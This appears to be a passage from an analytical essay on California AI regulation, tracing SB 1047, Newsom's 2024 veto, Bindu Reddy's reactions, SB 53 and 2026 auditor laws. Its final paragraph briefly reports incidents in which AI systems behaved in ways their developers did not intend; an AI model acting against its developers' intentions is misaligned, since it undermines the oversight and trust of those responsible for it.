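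Under SB 1047 the state agency could have made that change from 2027, but it would have had little effect. At the 2024 prices used above, a model trained with 10^25 operations cost about $10 million, and the bill covered only models that also cost more than $100 million. The cost test that protected startups would have exempted such models too, and only the legislature could have removed it. Without that test, a threshold of 10^25 would have covered Llama 3.1 405B, and Meta would immediately have faced the question of whether to keep publishing the model's weights. The small company's fine-tuning run would still have used less than 1/20,000 of the threshold amount of compute.

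## The veto, Reddy's response and what followed

Newsom explained his veto in a letter to the state Senate on 29 September 2024. His reasons had little in common with those the bill's opponents had given him.

### Newsom's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) first objected to how the bill selected models. Its thresholds depended on computation and cost, but he thought smaller, specialised models might turn out to be "equally or even more dangerous". He argued that a law covering only the largest models could therefore give the public "a false sense of security".

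Newsom objected here that the bill regulated too little, while most opponents had complained that it regulated too much, and it is hard to see what amendment would have satisfied both. Lowering the thresholds would have met his objection but also extended the bill to companies it did not cover. Abacus.AI might have been one of them, since its Dracarys models were fairly small and specialised in programming.

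The objection has some force because, judging by the 2026 figures for Claude, a threshold of 10^26 operations can miss very capable models. Those models came from a leading lab, though, and were hardly the small, specialised ones Newsom had in mind. But a law that covers part of a danger does harm only if people then neglect the rest, and Newsom gave no reason to expect that. He could have signed the bill and asked for another on smaller models.

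Newsom also complained that the bill ignored how people use AI. He said it did not consider whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Andrew Ng had likewise wanted the state to regulate uses of AI. The journalists Ben Fritz and Preetika Rana, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his response to the veto, illustrated the point by noting that a small model may deal with electrical grids or medical records while a large one does customer service.

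Mowshowitz replied that the bill did not restrict functions. He wrote that once a developer had established that a model was safe to release, it was "in the clear". This was an overstatement, because the bill would still have required audits and incident reports after release. His main point was that people can quickly adapt a general model to almost any purpose, so rules about particular purposes come too late.

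Which approach works better depends on the harm. If a hospital uses a model to decide who gets treatment first, a regulator can inspect the hospital. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a nerve agent will not register as a high-risk user, and only the developer is in a position to test beforehand whether the model would help. SB 1047 was mostly about dangers like the nerve agent, so Newsom's criterion suited it badly. The criterion fits attacks on infrastructure better, since a utility can strengthen its defences whatever model the attacker has. On the day of the veto, Newsom signed SB 896, which requires the state's emergency office to study AI threats to infrastructure. According to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), the office was already working on energy and would move on to water and then communications.

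Newsom's last reason, the lack of evidence, comes closest to Reddy's argument that the bill was premature. He wrote that California should not settle for a law "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis", by which he presumably meant a study of what AI systems can do and how fast that is changing.

But Newsom wrote in his veto message that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that safety protocols "must be adopted". He disagreed with anyone who saw no problem to solve, and thought California might well have to act alone if Congress did nothing. He named possible sources of evidence, including the federal US AI Safety Institute and risk studies by his own agencies. The same day, he asked three experts to help develop "workable guardrails": Fei-Fei Li, Berkeley dean Jennifer Chayes, and Tino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank.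 Reddy's reply to Musk had not proposed any way to gather more evidence.

According to his office, Senator Scott Wiener answered that some of the world's leading AI minds had crafted the bill and that it was "patently absurd" to suggest it had no empirical basis. That is a weak reply, since experts can write a law before they have evidence to support it. Mowshowitz gave a better one, asking how Newsom could want to regulate AI without wanting to find out what the models could do, when the bill would mainly have made developers write, publish and follow safety protocols.

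Newsom's letter referred to innovation only in general terms and did not mention open source, startups or the danger of protecting large labs. The AI Alliance had asked for a veto largely on those grounds.

### Why he vetoed it

Many of the bill's supporters did not believe Newsom's explanation. Mowshowitz pointed out that Newsom had worried weeks earlier about the bill's "chilling effect" on smaller players but now objected that it left them out. The journalist Kelsey Piper blamed lobbyists and wrote that Newsom would have vetoed a more comprehensive bill too. Mowshowitz thought several things might have motivated the veto, including honest concern for the industry, successful lobbying and Newsom's presidential ambitions. Wiener complained that the governor's office had not raised these criticisms while there was still time to change the bill.

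None of this shows that lobbying was decisive in the veto. Newsom's phrase "chilling effect" also appears in the *Open Letter* that asked him for a veto, but lawyers and politicians often use it. His choice of Li as an adviser looks more significant, because she had campaigned against the bill and Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her company. But Stanford and Berkeley had been working with his administration since 2023, so he didn't need a lobbyist to find her or Chayes.

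The best evidence that the size threshold was not Newsom's main objection came a year later, when he signed SB 53, which also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. He more likely objected to what SB 1047 required of companies, which fits his earlier remark about a chilling effect. Mowshowitz could find only one person who took any of Newsom's letter as sincere, the policy analyst Dean Ball, an early critic of SB 1047. Ball believed in particular the promise to regulate AI later, which Newsom kept by signing SB 53.

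There is no evidence that Reddy influenced the veto. Newsom did not mention her, and she is not known to have contacted his office. Both thought people knew too little about the dangers, but so did many others who wrote to him that month.

### What Reddy wrote afterwards

Reddy celebrated on X, writing "Wow! We won!" in one post. In another, she wrote that California had come close to "being Europe" and credited "one person", whom she did not name, with preventing this. She accused incumbents of lobbying at the federal level and said that the next goal was to rescind President Biden's executive order on AI. Both posts are available through an aggregator, so some of their context may be missing.

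The comparison with Europe is only partly fair. The European Union's AI Act, which had become law that summer, mostly sorts AI systems by use and places heavy duties on uses it considers high-risk, which SB 1047 did not do. The Act also has special rules for the most powerful general models, with a compute threshold of 10^25 operations, and SB 1047 resembled that part. Newsom's preference for rules about "high-risk environments" was, if anything, closer to the European model than the bill he vetoed. Mowshowitz warned the bill's opponents about such use-based rules. He predicted a growing list of things that developers must not let an AI do, many of them vague, and thought open models would not be exempt. Ball had the same worry, and pointed out that companies seeking California state contracts already had to document all their uses of generative AI.

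The remark about incumbents is the first known time Reddy used anything like the entrenchment argument. Her complaint was about Washington, where it is more plausible because OpenAI had asked for federal regulation when it opposed SB 1047. It would have been a weak charge against the bill itself, which Google, Meta and OpenAI had all opposed, as Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) noted. Companies on Reddy's side lobbied in Washington too. By January 2025 Andreessen Horowitz had "made inroads with the Trump administration", according to Axios (2025), and was promoting what it called a Little Tech agenda, which included protecting open-source models.

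Reddy's tone was typical of the winning side. Ng opened his letter *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* with "We won!" and wrote that open source had come closer to a major blow than many people realised. Yann LeCun and Marc Andreessen also welcomed the veto. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, criticised it. Nathan Calvin, of the centre's lobbying arm, called it "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble" because catastrophic threats might appear quickly. Wiener said the veto left the developers of extremely powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

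The economist Samuel Hammond predicted that opponents of SB 1047 would regret defeating such a narrow bill. It applied to a handful of companies and a short list of catastrophes, and a legislature that still wanted to regulate AI might next try a much broader one. Lawmakers were clearly willing to legislate on AI, as Newsom had signed 17 other AI bills in the month before the veto, on subjects from deepfakes to health insurance.

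### The end of Biden's order

Reddy saw her next goal achieved within four months. On 20 January 2025, hours after taking office, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. TechCentral reported that the Republican platform had promised this in 2024, so it was party policy well before Reddy named it as a goal. *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* (Frazier, 2025) describes the revocation as a campaign promise kept.

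The revocation is in tension with Reddy's argument in August that nobody yet understood exactly how AI could be dangerous, because Biden's order was one of the few measures meant to find out. It required leading developers to share safety test results with the federal government and led to the creation of the US AI Safety Institute, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). Newsom had cited that institute as a source of evidence. Reddy could reconcile her two positions by arguing that the government learned too little from the order to justify the trouble it caused, or that private researchers would do the work better, but she is not known to have made either argument.

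Despite the celebrations, the revocation had limited practical effect. It stopped the reporting requirements, but Axios noted that federal agencies had already carried out much of the rest of the order.

The removal of the federal rules also gave Wiener a new argument for a state law. He told Politico, in *A State's Issue*, that the Trump administration did not believe in regulating the technology industry, so protecting the public was "going to have to happen at the state level". OpenAI and the eight members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 had wanted Washington to deal with these risks instead, which was now harder to recommend.

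### SB 53

Wiener returned the year after the veto with SB 53, though some supporters of SB 1047 had expected nothing more to happen. *SB 1047 gets vetoed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had argued that there might not be another try, since bills tend to come back only when a dedicated and influential interest group keeps pushing them. Newsom's experts released their final report on 17 June 2025, and the California Governor's Office (2025) presented it as the scientific basis for "workable guardrails". Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. His office said that the law built on the report's recommendations, and Newsom said that it "strikes that balance" between protecting communities and letting the industry thrive (California Governor's Office, 2025).

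SB 53 is mainly a transparency law. Large developers must write and follow a protocol for managing catastrophic risk, publish reports on their models and tell the state about serious safety incidents, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). The law also protects whistleblowers and revives the plan for CalCompute. Its strictest requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, whereas SB 1047's test was based on what a model cost to train.

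Wiener left most of SB 1047's disputed provisions out of SB 53. The new law does not forbid developers to release a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and it has no shutdown requirement or annual audit. It also does not make developers liable for harm their models cause, as *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports* explained while the bill was still in the legislature. The article also described the bill as designed to spare startups and researchers who fine-tune other companies' models or use open ones, which is roughly what Abacus.AI does. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, the fine for a $100 million model could have been $10 million, but only if the violation had done harm or created an imminent threat.

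SB 53 kept the duties to publish and report but dropped the rule about unreasonable risk. The argument that regulation was premature had always been weak against those duties, though it was strong against the rule. Newsom had also commissioned the kind of study he had said was missing. SB 53 should therefore have been much easier to accept for someone who opposed SB 1047 only because it came too early. It is unclear whether Reddy saw it that way, as no comment of hers on SB 53 has surfaced.

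Andreessen Horowitz was not satisfied. Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, said states should go after harmful uses and "not dictate how technologists build technology". KQED made the opposite criticism in its headline, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

Hammond's prediction looks half right so far. The catastrophic-risk law that passed is weaker than SB 1047, so the bill's opponents have little reason to regret defeating it. But they also got a good deal of other regulation. Latham & Watkins counted more than a dozen California AI laws in 2025 alone.

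In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI laws through lawsuits and conditions on federal grants, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026 as planned.

### Outside auditors

Federal policy changed direction in 2026. On 2 June the Trump administration issued an order under which national security agencies would measure AI models' hacking abilities and developers could volunteer unreleased models for assessment. Bharath Reddy, a policy analyst not to be confused with Bindu Reddy, writes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that within weeks the government had used this voluntary system to shape the release terms of two of the most powerful models. The same administration had revoked Biden's order, which had asked companies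 for test results.

The states, meanwhile, returned to the audits that SB 53 had left out. In July 2026 Illinois required major developers to have an independent audit every year, as SB 1047 would have done. On 9 September Newsom signed two laws about auditors, described in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 sets up a system for approving independent organisations to assess AI models. AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors, with standards for their independence. The register must be ready by 1 January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

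This approach is slower than SB 1047's, which would have required developers to hire auditors from January 2026, three years before the register's deadline. Critics had reason to ask in 2024 what standards those auditors would have applied. But the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the 2026 laws too, partly because national and international AI standards were still developing. Reddy had made recognisably the same argument in 2024, but the 2026 laws were meant to help settle those standards. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, supported both laws and asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do.

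Nine days later Newsom went further and ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, after a series of incidents in which AI systems behaved in ways their developers did not intend. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).
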